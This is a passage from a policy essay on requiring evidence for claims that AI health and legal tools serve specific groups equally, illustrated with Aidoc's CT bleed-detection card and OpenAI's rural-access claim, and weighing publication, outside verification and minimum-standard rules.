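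CHAI's completed example shows why the sample entry needs an interval for each group. The company Aidoc filled in the card for software that flags suspected bleeding in the brain on CT scans. Aidoc tested the software on 220 scans and reports that it caught 96.15% of bleeds and correctly cleared 94.83% of the other scans. Those percentages imply that it missed four of 104 bleeds. Aidoc also reports "no statistically significant interaction" between performance and age, gender or location, but four misses are too few to show much about any group. If half the bleeds were in women, the share caught would have had to differ between the sexes by roughly 18 points or more for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Aidoc wrote "None" under known biases, although the patients' race was unavailable.

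The retest schedule has to account for how fast products change, because by the time a six-month trial ends, most users may have stopped using the model it tested. A sensible schedule, which no source proposes, would repeat the automated comparisons for every new default model and the trials with people about every two years. Between trials, the claim would have to include the date and model version of the last trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version during a study but acknowledges that this doesn't solve the underlying problem.

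A forecast could use the same form. The British government could already fill in most entries for its promise about AI tutors, leave the result blank, and give a date for publishing it.

### The form for a claim about rural patients

OpenAI claims in its report on American healthcare that ChatGPT helps close access gaps for people far from a hospital. This claim is a fair test of the form because the company published an unusual amount about it.

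| Entry | What OpenAI has published | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A chapter called "Closing access gaps"; AI can help people "interpret information, prepare for care, and navigate gaps in access" | Complete, but open to several meanings |
| Population | People more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital | Partial |
| Comparison | Nothing on what they would otherwise do, or on how people nearer a hospital fare | Blank |
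| Measure | Number of health messages | Complete for use, blank for quality and benefit |
| Sample | Four weeks in late 2025, over 580,000 messages a week; no number of users | Partial |
| Version | "ChatGPT" | Blank |
| Retest date | None | Blank |
| Verifier | None; OpenAI analyzed its own data | Blank |

The population is only partly defined because OpenAI also describes these people as users in "underserved rural areas," which isn't the same as living half an hour from a hospital. A village with a small general hospital wouldn't count as a hospital desert, while a suburb with bad roads might. OpenAI's other publications don't supply the missing details, since its health scores and error rates cover all users together.

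OpenAI could complete the form with little work by making a narrower claim, such as "People in hospital deserts send ChatGPT more than 580,000 health messages a week." That claim needs only a number of users and a check by someone outside the company, with no comparison group. By the earlier calculation, a claim of equal quality would need about 1,090 graded answers from hospital deserts and as many from elsewhere.

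The company would need a trial to keep the words "closing gaps." The results might look like this, with invented figures. Among adults more than 30 minutes from a hospital who developed a new symptom, six months with ChatGPT raised the share who sought the right level of care by 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 11), compared with whatever they used before. Among adults nearer a hospital, the increase was 3 points (0 to 6). The gap would then have narrowed by 5 points (about 1 to 9). Nobody has published any of these measurements for any assistant.

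### Objections to the rule

The rule covers only the groups a claimant chooses to name, so it does not require collecting everyone's ethnicity, disability or schooling, which would be intrusive and could do harm if leaked. Many of the named groups are easy to study without sensitive records. Testers can translate questions, sort answers by rough location, or recruit volunteers who state their own schooling. These methods don't work for people with good reason to stay hidden. If a charity says its legal chatbot helps undocumented migrants, for example, a list of migrants who took part in a trial could get them deported. The charity could safely test the chatbot's answers on written cases, but that would not show whether migrants were better off.

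Cost is a more common complaint. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final text of HTI-5, justifies dropping requirements partly by arguing that lower barriers to entry will increase competition and give healthcare providers more choice. OpenAI objects that the FDA could demand performance data on a consumer device for every potential disease, which OpenAI calls "neither feasible nor necessary." A claim-linked rule avoids that problem because a company that advertises help with asthma would need evidence only about asthma.

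Even a small firm can afford some of the evidence. If a nurse costs $60 an hour and takes five minutes to grade an answer, grading the 2,180 answers needed to compare two groups costs about $10,900. But a trial of whether a product narrows a gap needs more than 10,000 people, which at $50 each comes to over half a million dollars. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests shared templates and calculators to lower the cost, but rejects a lighter version of its standards because a strength in one part of a study can't make up for a weakness in another. Those tools would make a trial easier to design but wouldn't reduce the cost of participants. Unless governments or charities pay for some trials, only large companies could afford to claim that their products narrow gaps.

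Developers will also tune their products to whatever the form measures. Keeping the test questions secret limits this, and a trial limits it further, because a company can't easily train a model to make the trial's participants recover from an illness. Some tuning is welcome. For example, Yoruba speakers gain if a developer names them and then works on Yoruba. But no change to the tests would help the groups that no company names, which gain nothing from tuning and may lose if engineers move to the named groups.

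Some groups are too small to report on. If a group scores 80% on 50 graded answers, the margin of error is about plus or minus 11 points, and if it has very few users, a published total could identify someone. Testers can combine several years of data or use data from similar groups to improve the estimate, although the second method can hide a real difference between groups. Where neither works, the result should be marked "not established," and whoever makes the claim should stop naming that group in it. Speakers of a language with a few hundred users may never get a reliable figure, even if the developer is willing to provide one.

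A company could also narrow a gap by making answers worse for the group that does better. If scores of 90% and 75% became 76% and 75%, the gap would fall from 15 points to 1 without either group gaining. Something like this happened on a small scale in the customer-support study. To expose such losses, the requirement should make companies publish each group's score next to its previous one, never the gap alone. That is enough in most cases, but it doesn't settle what to do when shorter, plainer answers help one group and leave out details that another group used.

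The most serious problem, as in consumer law, is that companies can retreat into vague language. A company that claims to close "gaps for rural patients" would have to report eight entries, but it could avoid reporting any by promising "health help for all" instead. Surveys of what readers take a slogan to promise would help here too, but companies can invent phrases faster than regulators can test them. A company could also say nothing. If OpenAI stopped publishing its counts from hospital deserts, for example, the public would know less than it does now.

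A claim-linked rule can't solve this by itself. Adding the World Health Organization's trigger, wide use, would help, because an assistant with hundreds of millions of users would have to report results by group even if its maker never mentioned equality. A combined rule could require results for a short standard set of groups, such as speakers of the main languages, from any widely used assistant, and add whichever groups a company names in its claims. This combination is also new, and it gives up some of the claim-linked rule's main attraction, that a company can avoid reporting by not making the claim.

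### Three strengths of rule

Governments could require claimants only to publish the form, to publish it and have an outsider check it, or to meet a minimum standard for every group they name.

| Rule | What it would catch | What it would miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | Claims with no evidence, or with evidence about the wrong people | False or flattering figures | Running the tests |
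| Publish with outside verification | Also false figures and badly chosen samples | Poor results that the company reports honestly | Paying the checkers and giving them access |
| Meet a minimum for every named group | Also poor results that the company reports honestly | Groups that the company stops serving | Agreeing on the minimum; lost service where companies can't reach it |

The best evidence on requiring publication alone comes from the US rule on publishing 31 facts about predictive tools in health records, and it isn't encouraging. According to the California Attorney General, ONC said in its proposal to abolish the facts that there was no public evidence of any doctor, nurse or administrator opening one. Healthcare Dive reported that ONC also had no evidence that the facts had led anyone to remove a deficient algorithm.

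The attorney general replied that hospitals do want such information. In a state inquiry that began in 2022, many hospitals said they had little insight into how a tool worked and relied on the vendor's assurance that it was unbiased. In a CHAI survey with just over 150 responses, about 90% rated transparency as important. But CHAI was surveying its own members, and people who value information don't necessarily read it. Opponents of the requirement also had little data. It had been in force for less than a year when ONC proposed to drop it, which left little time to look for effects on patients.

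Patients won't read an eight-entry form either, but journalists, rival companies, hospital purchasers and state attorneys general probably will. A blank entry next to "comparison" would be useful to all of them. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to demand such facts in their purchase contracts. People who use an assistant at home can't do that, so a public form matters more for them.

Outside checking finds problems that companies don't volunteer, but it falls short if the findings aren't published. Nonalgorithmic reports that in the first three months of Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approvals, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. The agency didn't tell the public, which learned of the demands through a lawsuit.

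It isn't settled who would do the checking. CHAI planned a national network of laboratories to test developers' claims. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI nutrition label is now open source* quotes an editorial in which Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, and Keith Woeltje considered this about as feasible as "building a sandcastle on the beach during a category five hurricane." Regrading a random tenth of the 2,180 answers is more realistic. It would cost about $1,100 at the nurse's rate above and would reveal careless or generous grading. To detect a badly chosen sample, the checker would also need to see how the company picked the conversations.

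Even careful verifiers may disagree about a result. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites research on the social and behavioral sciences in which 74% of reanalyses of the same data reached the original conclusion, but only 34% closely matched the original estimate. Verifiers should therefore state whether they only confirmed the arithmetic, reanalyzed the data using other reasonable methods, or repeated the test with new people.

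Publishing is probably enough for claims about availability or use, since outsiders can check prices and languages themselves and a wrong usage figure harms few people. Claims of equal quality, equal benefit or a narrower gap are worth the cost of verifying, because people may act on them when they're ill or facing eviction.

None of the proposals above sets a minimum for every group. Aidoc's study had an overall goal of 80% for catching bleeds and for clearing healthy scans. Applying that goal to each group would be a natural extension, and it would rule out small samples. Even if the software caught every bleed, a group would need at least 17 bleeds for its 95% confidence interval to lie entirely above 80%.

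If a minimum score required an assistant to reach 85% in every language it supports, its maker might drop Igbo rather than improve it, and Igbo speakers would lose answers that were imperfect but useful. A minimum makes most sense where a wrong answer is worse than no answer and experts agree on the right one, as when someone describes the symptoms of a stroke. In such cases, the rule could require the assistant to be equally reliable at sending people in every named group to emergency care. For advice on sore throats, publishing the scores could be enough.
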